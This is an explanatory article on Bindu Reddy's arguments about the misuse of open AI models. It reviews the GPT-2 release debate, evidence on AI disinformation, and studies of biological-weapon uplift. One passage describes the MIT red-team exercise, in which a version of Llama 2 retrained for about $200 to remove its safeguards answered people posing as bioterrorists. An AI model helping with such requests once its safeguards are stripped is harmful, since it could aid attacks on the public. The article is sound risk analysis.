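# Bindu Reddy on AI misuse: bioweapons, cyberattacks and open models

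## What has Bindu Reddy said about AI misuse?

Bindu Reddy is the chief executive and co-founder of Abacus.AI, a San Francisco company that sells AI assistants and software agents to businesses. She is a prominent advocate of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Critics of open release worry that someone will use such a model to make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or spread disinformation. Reddy generally answers safety warnings by saying that powerful models are already free to download and the predicted disasters have not happened.

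Reddy's background is in running software products. According to me.sh's *Bindu Reddy*, a third-party profile and not a strong source, she was head of product for Google Apps from 2005 to 2009, then ran a start-up, Post Intelligence, until its acquisition in 2017. She was a general manager at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, for the next two years and has led Abacus.AI since April 2019. Tom White, in *Bindu Reddy, CEO of Abacus.AI*, an interview on the technology news site GeekWire, names the same employers and reports that Abacus.AI has raised over $90 million from backers including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. On X, where she has about 192,000 followers, Reddy has called herself an "open source AI zealot", though the phrase does not appear in the copy of her profile that SuperX, a site that tracks X accounts, held in April 2026.

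Reddy has a commercial interest in the question. She told White that the agents made by her company, Abacus.AI, switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and "our own fine-tuned models like Dracarys and Smaug". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen material, and a company that wants full control over the result needs a model it can download. Reddy recommends Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, as a base for fine-tuning. In September 2026 Abacus.AI released three models of its own, which its press release, *Abacus.AI Launches the Smaug Line of Open-Weight Models* (2026), describes as tuned for business agents. Limits on open release could therefore leave the company with fewer models to build on and fewer products. Reddy also has an interest in closed models, because her company sells access to them, and she names one, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, as her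 first choice for difficult reasoning. These interests don't make her arguments wrong, but they are a reason to want evidence for her general assurances.

### Open models, misuse and marginal risk

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer produces through training. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and modify it. People often call such models open source, as Reddy does. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users can reach it only through a service where the developer can monitor use and refuse requests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who favour openness, explain the distinction in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024), with OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example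 of a closed model and Meta's Llama-2 as an open one.

The most important factor in misuse is whether a developer can correct a mistake. Misuse here means harm that people do on purpose with an AI system, as opposed to harm from the system's own behaviour. Developers use safeguards such as training, filters and monitoring to try to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a closed Microsoft tool that people used to make nude images of the singer Taylor Swift. Microsoft quickly fixed the tool. Nobody can fix an open model this way, because malicious users have their own copies and can remove the safeguards.

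Whether an open model makes the world more dangerous depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful or closely related task with the model than without it. Researchers usually measure uplift by giving a model to one group and comparing its results with those of a control group, which typically has only the internet. Marginal risk is a broader idea. It is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines and textbooks. If a chatbot repeats a passage about a dangerous virus that is also on Wikipedia, the transcript may look alarming, but the marginal risk is close to zero.

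Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst first specifies the threat, including who the attacker is and how they would use the model. The analyst then establishes how large the risk already is without open models and what defences exist. After that, the analyst examines the evidence for any added risk from open models and asks how easily people could defend themselves against it. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

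Fraudulent email shows why the order matters. A language model can write a message that tricks the reader into giving up a password. But fraudsters wrote such messages before language models existed, and some of the main defences, such as spam filters and browser warnings, do not depend on readers spotting bad prose. Showing that a model writes good scam emails therefore covers only a small part of the analysis. The procedure does not always favour openness. TWIML AI's *Assessing the Risks of Open AI Models with Sayash Kapoor* (2024), a podcast episode about the paper, covers biosecurity and non-consensual sexual images, the latter described in its summary as a "growing problem" with open image generators.

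One difficulty is choosing what to compare open models with. Narayanan and Kapoor found very little evidence that open language models help bad actors more than closed ones do, or even more than tools with no AI in them. These claims are different, because an open model might help bad actors much more than a search engine does but hardly more than a closed model whose safeguards are easy to get around. If analysts compare each new open model only with the previous one, they may also overlook small increases that add up to a large one.

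### Her statements in date order

Reddy's earliest relevant remark is a post on X quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, *AI #38* (mid-November 2023). Reddy had given GPT-4 a hard task and received false answers. She called language models "glorified next word predictors" and concluded, "More proof that we shouldn't be regulating AI prematurely."

Gary Marcus and Mowshowitz, who hold very different views of AI, both rejected the inference. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, agreed with Reddy about the models' weaknesses but replied that unreliable systems need regulation because people will use them anyway. Mowshowitz thought she was underrating the models, and argued that greater capability makes regulation more necessary, since its purpose is to govern the stronger systems still to come. He also guessed that Reddy would oppose regulating AI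 under almost any circumstances, though she did not say this. The critics seem right about the inference, because an argument based on the models' weakness stops applying as they improve, and Reddy herself now expects AI to automate most white-collar work by 2028.

A second remark probably dates from around the same time, although it survives in a later profile, KDnuggets' *Bindu Reddy*, from about February 2026. "Three years ago," it begins, "they" refused to release GPT-3 as an open-source model because they thought it "too dangerous". Models ten times as powerful are now "available in the wild", Reddy continues, and "There has literally been no danger whatsoever!" GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so three years later would be 2023. If that is right, the remark describes the open models of 2023 and not those available when the profile appeared. (OpenAI's best-known decision to delay a release over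 misuse concerned the earlier GPT-2, in 2019.)

SuperX's selection of her most popular posts includes two from 2024. In one, dated 3 March, she attacked an Indian rule that, as she described it, required government approval for every company deploying a generative model. "India just kissed its future goodbye!" she wrote, objecting that a company would need permission for "merely deploying a 7b open source model". A 7b model has seven billion parameters, which is small. Her complaint was about delay and bureaucracy, and she did not discuss what the rule was meant to prevent.

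On 17 April she praised VASA-1, a Microsoft research system that turns one photograph and a voice recording into a realistic video of a person talking. She called it "amazing" and said her favourite use would be to bring back old actors such as Cary Grant. She did not mention that it could also be used to impersonate a politician or a relative, but one enthusiastic post is weak evidence of what she thinks about deepfakes.

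One post in the same selection comes near the subject of online manipulation. In late July 2025 Reddy wrote that she was "beginning to PANIC" because so many replies to her seemed to come from bots, and asked whether the site had more AI bots than real people. She was half joking, and was complaining about the quality of the replies she was getting. She didn't mention propaganda or elections.

Her fullest statement is the interview with White. It carries no date, but it treats Opus 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 as current and refers to benchmarks "in 2026", which points to the early months of that year. Reddy says that OpenAI once called GPT-3 too dangerous to release, and that much stronger models are now "freely available". "The sky hasn't fallen," she adds. Later she returns to the point:

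- She was "initially sympathetic to AI safety concerns", but "the predicted disasters simply haven't materialized" even though vastly more powerful models are free.
- The biggest risk of rejecting openness is being "paralyzed by hypothetical scenarios while our competitors are shipping".
- The "real existential risk" is "falling so far behind in the AI race" that the United States loses its economic and technological leadership.

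In her remark about early sympathy, Reddy presents her position as a change of mind in response to events. It is unclear when she felt this sympathy. She was already arguing against regulation by November 2023, so either the sympathy came earlier or it never extended to supporting rules.

Both 2026 pieces are promotional. GeekWire states that its newsroom and editorial staff "were not involved in the creation of this content". The answers include rocket emojis, which suggests that someone typed them, and the questions are friendly. White asks about the biggest risk of not embracing openness but never about the risks of embracing it. KDnuggets labels its profile "Sponsored Content" without naming the sponsor, but the web address contains "abacus", so Reddy's company is the most likely sponsor. These pieces are poor evidence about whether open models are safe, but reasonably good evidence of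 the position Reddy wants the public to associate with her, since she was free to put it as she liked.

The KDnuggets profile is also the only place where she appears to acknowledge specific kinds of misuse. It describes her as "keenly aware" of deepfakes, misinformation and algorithmic bias. According to the profile, she believes large corporations have strong incentives to deal with these problems because they want to keep their market position and avoid a backlash. The profile does not quote her directly on any of this.

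If she does hold that view, it fits closed models much better than open ones. Microsoft had a reputation to protect when its image tool produced the Taylor Swift pictures, but a person running a modified model at home has no market position to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor report that people have widely used offshoots of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and they accept that open image and voice generators pose a significant risk compared with closed ones. So "no danger whatsoever" is false of open AI in general, but Reddy was talking about language models, and her claim has to be judged on those.

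She has warned about careless use of AI by well-meaning people, which is a different problem from misuse. In March 2026, in a post that me.sh reproduces, she predicted that Amazon would ban code changes made with generative AI, and warned companies that their bugs would "sky-rocket" if they embraced AI "BLINDLY".

### Which arguments are her own

Advocates of open models rely on at least three arguments about misuse, and it is easy to credit Reddy with all of them.

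In both 2026 pieces, her main reply to safety concerns is that no disaster has followed open release. She does not say which predictions of disaster she has in mind, who made them, or how large a harm would count as one. She also does not separate misuse from the fear that AI systems will act against people on their own. She told White that open models would probably match Opus 4.5 within six months. If open models improve that quickly, her argument is harder to extend into the future, because the good record of older models will cover less and less of what people can download.

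Reddy also makes a version of the argument about China. "If American labs stay closed while China democratizes access," she says, the United States is "essentially handing them the keys to global developer mindshare". She expects developers around the world to build on whichever models are free. If the United States loses its lead, she says, talent will move to China, the dollar will weaken as a reserve currency, and American stock markets and venture capital will suffer. She is mainly advising American companies on what to publish. Her remark about "hypothetical scenarios" suggests that she would say the same to legislators, but in the interview she does not discuss any law restricting open models. Her argument does not depend on how dangerous the models are, so it would apply equally if they gave attackers substantial help. A reader would then have to weigh that harm against the harm of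 losing the lead.

When Reddy says that something is "freely available", she means the models. She does not argue, in either of the 2026 pieces or in the posts quoted above, that the dangerous information is already available. Narayanan and Kapoor make that argument when they discuss a paper by MIT researchers on AI and biosecurity. They write that the information those researchers obtained from open models was widely available on the internet, including on Wikipedia.

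She has also made no direct statement in any of these sources about biological weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks or SB 1047, the 2024 California AI safety bill. She has posted more than 17,000 times on X, so she may well have addressed them somewhere. The only evidence quoted here of her view on bioweapons and hacking is her general claim that the predicted disasters have not happened.

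## Does the lack of a disaster so far show that the warnings were wrong?

Reddy's remark that "the sky hasn't fallen" relies on a warning OpenAI once gave about one of its own models. She names GPT-3, but OpenAI offered that model as a paid service. It held back GPT-2, in February 2019. At the time, OpenAI feared disinformation and spam, not bioweapons.

### The GPT-2 warning

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water, and a good sample usually took a few tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed malicious uses the company could imagine, including misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published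 a much smaller version and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It called this an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to gain time for discussion.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford language researcher, argued for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses and atom bombs, and deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. On this view, the best defence against a deceptive technology is to make its powers widely known, which open release helps to do. People who know about photo editing are harder to fool, for example, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons protects nobody from fallout. Zhang made an exception for sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies,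 which "should never be made easily accessible". This argument for openness therefore would not cover a model that substantially helped someone make a virus.

Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). His main worry was astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Near-identical wording had exposed many fake comments supporting the end of US net neutrality rules, but a model like GPT-2 could word each comment differently at very little cost. Zelikman doubted that public awareness would help as much as it had with Photoshop, because people communicate almost entirely through written and spoken language. He expected someone to copy the model within months anyway, but he thought a fairly low-stakes case was a good opportunity to work out rules for harder ones.

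In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, estimated that another organisation could train its own copy of GPT-2 for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. He thought that withholding the model would therefore give everyone a couple of months to prepare. But it would not stop the attacker he feared most, a foreign government trying to sway an election, and it would keep the model from small organisations that might build defences with it. Howard wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

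OpenAI published larger versions in stages and released the full model in November 2019. Before the full release, its partners at Cornell asked people how credible they found the model's text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model, although the medium-sized version had scored only 6.07. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

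Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI at the time and later moved to its rival Anthropic, reviewed the episode in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). He concluded that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly with much better models released far later, and with less serious effects than OpenAI had expected. The most disruptive use, low-grade content that people generate to make money online, was not on OpenAI's list. Clark thinks people who forecast AI risks can be right about what will happen but have a poor record on when, at what scale and how badly.

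This partly supports Reddy. OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, and by 2024 Clark himself had become wary of proposals that would make large open models harder to deploy. But by Clark's account, the misuses OpenAI had predicted arrived with later systems, so the safe release of one model is weak evidence that its successors will be safe.

### What happened with disinformation

Disinformation is the fairest test of the 2019 warning, because people have had years to try it. AI can change people's minds in experiments, which typically measure how far people agree with a statement before and after they read AI-written text or talk to a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review, models in these experiments are at least as persuasive as non-expert humans, and larger models are more persuasive. In one study it cites, people changed their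 beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after interacting with an AI system, compared with 9 points after interacting with other people.

Other studies deal with subjects closer to propaganda. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared people who had talked with a model to a control group and randomly varied the models' instructions, which lets researchers attribute changes of opinion to the conversation itself. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models can persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. These results are worrying, but participants in an experiment have agreed to pay attention. A propagandist must first get people to read the message, and opponents can use the same tools to answer it.

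Outside the laboratory, AI seems to help propagandists mainly by saving them work. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who fight propaganda in Taiwan and India, and people in India who make it, such as political consultants and influencers. Deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor its main effect. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. AI helped propagandists work across languages and formats and evade detection. It could save state-backed campaigns work in the same ways. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) uses real material from Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations to test how far users can get current models to help with this work, but it does not test whether anyone believes the results.

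The US midterm elections of November 2026 show how quickly the use of AI can grow. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, counted 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Campaigns and political groups had spent more than $137 million on these videos by 11 October, compared with less than $50,000 that the group detected in the 2024 campaigns. More than 70% of the 2026 videos carried no notice that they contained AI. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, relays a later figure of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter, over 3,000 times the amount for 2024. About 90% of those advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

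Many of these videos may have been harmless. Some campaigns used AI to generate shots, such as a handshake, that they would once have bought as stock footage. Others showed opponents saying things they had never said. An advertisement for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender.

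The spending figures measure how much campaigns used AI, not whether it changed anyone's vote. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false claims may influence voters who know an advertisement is AI-made, and that other voters may decide to believe nothing. These are an expert's concerns, not measured effects. Earlier research cited in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) suggests that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how voters see one candidate. The spending figures also don't separate open models from closed ones, so they can't show that open release caused the increase.

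The record on disinformation, then, does count against the more dramatic fears. People have had many opportunities to cause a visible disaster with AI-written text or AI-made video, and none of these studies shows that anyone has swung an election with either. A gradual loss of trust is harder to rule out, because it could go quite far without looking like a disaster.

### Why rare disasters are different

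A quiet period is good evidence against a warning of frequent harm. Suppose someone had warned that open models would cause one major attack a year on average. If they were right, the chance of seeing none in three years would be about 5%, so three quiet years would make the warning hard to believe. Those years would be much weaker evidence against a warning of one attack a century. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, drew a similar contrast in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. She said there is a huge sample of successful and failed cyberattacks to study, but fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history.

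For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. It asked them to estimate the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

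If the true annual risk is one of these two figures and stays constant, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of three years without an epidemic is 0.997³ under the lower figure and 0.985³ under the higher one. Dividing 0.997³ by 0.985³ shows how strongly that record supports the lower figure.

| Years without an epidemic | Probability if the yearly risk is 0.3% | Probability if the yearly risk is 1.5% | Factor in favour of 0.3% |
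|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.1% | 95.6% | 1.04 |
| 20 | 94.2% | 73.9% | 1.27 |
| 190 | 56.5% | 5.7% | 10 |

A factor of 1.04 is very weak evidence. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely would, after three quiet years, give the lower one a 51% probability. Their average estimate of the yearly risk would fall from 0.90% to 0.89%. The evidence would favour the lower figure by a factor of ten only after about 190 quiet years.

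Even three years overstates the relevant period, because the 1.5% figure applies only once AI has the capabilities in question. Most participants did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, found that OpenAI's closed model o3 had already done so by April 2025. The relevant period without a disaster was therefore less than two years in December 2026, and shorter for any open model that reached the same level later.

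Both figures are small, but the difference between them matters. An extra 1.2 percentage points of yearly risk, multiplied by 100,000 deaths, comes to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. However, the inputs are opinions, not measured rates, and opinions vary enormously. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey by the Institute in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* A quarter of the forecasters in that survey put a similar risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The survey's definition of "human-caused" also covers laboratory accidents, so not all of the risk comes from misuse.

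The experts also thought that precautions could remove most of the added risk. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Institute's own account of the first survey, describes a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median risk estimate in that scenario was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% with two sets of measures in place. One was to keep the most advanced models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The other was to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate assumes all these measures together, so it does not show how much closing the models would reduce the risk by itself.

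A sceptic can fairly reply that if twenty quiet years would barely count against a warning, warnings about almost any imagined catastrophe could be defended the same way. The record can't refute the 1.5% figure, but the calculation gives no reason to believe it either, so support for it has to come from other evidence. Clark accepts much of this. He writes that "strong claims demand strong evidence", and thinks OpenAI ran too few experiments in 2019 to justify each of its predictions of misuse.

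In 2025 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as too cautious given the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the company was setting up a burden of proof in which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them" (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). If a harm is rare and very large, evidence that strong might not appear until the disaster happens.

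Experiments can provide evidence for or against a warning before a disaster happens. Parry and colleagues questioned forecasters before and after a laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no significant help. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models were to find that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and their median estimate was 0.7%.

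## Do AI models help with biological weapons more than the internet does?

Several studies have examined whether AI helps people with dangerous biology, including the laboratory trial that led forecasters to lower their estimates. The most useful ones include a control group that can use only the internet, because a common argument for open models is that the dangerous information is already online.

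### The free-availability argument

The strongest version of the argument is that the facts are public, so a model that repeats them adds nothing. It also holds that facts were never the main obstacle, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well, and a chatbot supplies none of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the first part of the argument. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a paper by scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, supports the second by describing skill, rather than knowledge, as often the main barrier for an untrained person. Reflection AI, which released its open-weight model Beam in November 2026, also cites practical barriers. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company judges that Beam adds little risk partly because comparable capability is already widely available, including in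 other open models. This is closer to Reddy's point, which is about the availability of free models rather than information.

Even some critics of open release accept that the relevant information is public. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues wrote in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) that online resources and scientific papers contain enough information to map out several routes to a dangerous virus, at least for a reader with the right technical skills.

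The counterargument is that a model can tutor a beginner, which a library can't do. A beginner may not know which of a thousand papers matters, what a paper leaves out, or why an experiment has failed. A model can select the relevant material, explain it at the reader's level and suggest what went wrong. In a 2026 study led by Amazon researchers, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues describe the concern as a model helping a non-expert turn "dispersed information into a coherent plan of action".

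Scientists at SecureBio also dispute the second part of the argument. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) separate routine laboratory skills from expert judgement. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. But most of those graduates had teachers and a working laboratory, so the figure is little evidence of how a person would manage alone.

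Experiments can test at least part of this dispute. If the free-availability argument is right, people with a model should do no better than people with a search engine.

### Early studies, 2023 and 2024

Gopal and colleagues held their exercise at MIT in 2023. Seventeen people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, posed as bioterrorists and spent one to three hours asking two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. The version with its original safeguards almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the other, which developers had retrained to ignore those safeguards, nearly always tried to answer. Nobody gathered enough information to obtain the virus, although one participant came very close.

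Retraining the model to remove its safeguards had cost about $200, so the exercise is good evidence that refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. But it does not show how much further participants got with AI than they would have with the internet alone, because all of them had both models and could search the web, and there was no internet-only control group.

RAND, an American research institute, made that comparison in early 2024. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta and colleagues report that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were (p = 0.64). A p-value that high means chance alone would often produce a difference at least this large. With only 15 teams, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

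OpenAI published a larger study at about the same time, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some used only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 wrote slightly more accurate and complete answers, and the biologists gained more than the students, but the differences were not statistically significant. These results were reassuring about 2023's models, which are now several generations old.

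### Expert-level test scores in 2025

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped to develop, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and a model or person gets credit only for choosing all the correct ones and no others. The model o3 matched a top team of virologists on this test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 also outperformed 94% of individual experts on questions in their own specialities.

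This weakens the first part of the free-availability argument, because search engines are bad at troubleshooting. But specialists wrote the questions in technical language. A beginner might not know what to ask, or might not notice a wrong answer.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used before, called AI Safety Level 3. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials with novices had shown notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to the decision. It also notes that earlier uplift trials were very small, some with only eight to ten participants. Anthropic described the safeguards as a precaution and did not claim that the model had definitely crossed its danger threshold.

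At the end of the year, the Los Alamos scientists published a pilot study conducted in a wet lab, a laboratory for hands-on work with biological material. Employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine, harmless task, and the control group could use only the internet. The pilot was too small to show whether the model helped.

### The trials of 2026

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts two newer studies. In one, AI greatly improved novices' answers to biology problems on a computer, but in the other it did not significantly improve novices' success in a laboratory.

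The computer-based study, by Zhang and colleagues, had 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks either with AI or with the internet alone. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems.

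The review repeats the paper's headline claim that novices with AI were "4.16 times more accurate". That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer. The estimated share of correct answers rose less, from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 2.63 to 6.87, so the effect is clear but its size is uncertain. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%.

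One exception was a long virology problem for which the researchers gave all the human participants the key published paper. The control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, which was not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, much of the model's usual advantage came from finding and selecting public information, and a paper's free availability is of little use to someone who doesn't know to look for it. A mistake in the task's instructions makes this result less certain.

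The laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is far more reassuring. In it, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience were randomly split into two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. People in both groups worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, on five tasks meant to represent the work of producing a virus.

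On the main measure, success at all three core tasks, four people in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate ran from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the trial doesn't rule out a sizeable benefit or handicap from AI.

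Other measures suggested a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

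The internet group's results also matter for the claim about practical skill. Without a teacher or AI, more than half of these beginners learned to grow cells, and a few completed the whole core sequence. So inexperience is a barrier but not an absolute one. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Gupta and colleagues returned to written plans, with many more participants than RAND. They recruited 527 people with limited relevant education, about 140 of whom worked on biological scenarios. One group planned with a pre-release Amazon model and another with a search engine. A third used the search engine first, then revised its plans with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale,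 for both new and revised plans. The model gave no material uplift on biological weapons, but it did on radiological weapons, and Amazon added safeguards before releasing it more widely.

That threshold is high, so the biology result doesn't rule out smaller improvements. It also concerns plans that nobody carried out. Still, it shows that the large gains on Zhang and colleagues' test questions don't automatically produce a better attack plan.

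### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation for the gap between the written tests and the laboratory results is that practical work is harder to learn from text. Participants in both groups of Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how healthy cells look or how to hold an instrument.

A later analysis by SecureBio and RAND suggests that bad advice also mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. One task began with a design decision that people could make entirely on a computer. The original study counted 56 participants as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several options, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a workable choice in their final attempt,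 and 12 of them succeeded.

This roughly doubles the apparent success rate at the hands-on stage, from 21% to 41%. The higher figure may overstate the novices' ability, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, as Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge. But if poor advice caused many of the failures, better models could prevent some that seemed to come from a lack of skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly written questions better. Greater uplift is therefore plausible today but not demonstrated, because nobody has yet published a repeat of the full laboratory trial with those models.

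Another limitation is the trial's size. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, which by their calculation left only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not rule out a real one. Their pooled estimate makes an increase of more than about 2.6 times unlikely for the models of mid-2025, but a smaller increase could still matter if many people tried.

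Most of these studies tested novices, but trained biologists may be a greater concern because they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. In Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans with the model than with the internet alone, though no plan was fully workable. METR, in an article by a co-author of the laboratory trial, says that studies of expert teams are essential but will be much harder to run. It also argues that the trial was good news overall, because the results suggested a lower risk than most experts had inferred from test scores.

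Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study, that many tasks in written tests are no longer very informative now that models have improved. The models' recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that experts consider most relevant to real risks.

### What the studies show about open models

Only two of these studies set out to test open-weight models: the MIT exercise in 2023 and a small trial that Reflection AI ran before releasing Beam. Neither had an internet-only control group, so none of the studies directly measures how much more an open model helps than the internet does. Conclusions about open models have to rest on studies of closed ones.

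Reflection AI gave ten people Beam and another ten Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. None had a scientific education. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a virus from a past pandemic. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi users averaged 6.6 and the Beam users 0.4, but most of the Kimi average came from one person who scored 56.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't establish this because it had no group working from the internet alone, but the many scores of zero suggest that an open model does not quickly turn a beginner into a competent planner. The score of 56 is harder to dismiss, since an attack needs only one capable person. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, more than most of the models compared. But a trial with refusals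 in place could understate how much help a determined user would get after removing them.

Open models now have the knowledge that caused concern in 2025. Beam, an open model, scored 52% on the text-only questions from a newer version of the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.1% for experts. GLM-5.2, another open model, scored 56.4%. These scores are not directly comparable with those from the 2025 version, but they make it hard to argue that expert-level answers are available only behind a company's safeguards.

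Reflection AI's case for releasing Beam is that it adds very little to what other open models can already do. That seems right, but it does not show whether open models as a group have made dangerous work easier than it was with a search engine.

METR suggests that developers could run large laboratory trials about twice a year and tighten a model's safeguards if a trial finds a problem. It says this works only for releases that the developer can reverse to a meaningful degree. Mistakes about an open-weight model's risks are harder to correct, so its publisher has a stronger reason to look for problems before release.

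### Filtering training data and screening DNA orders

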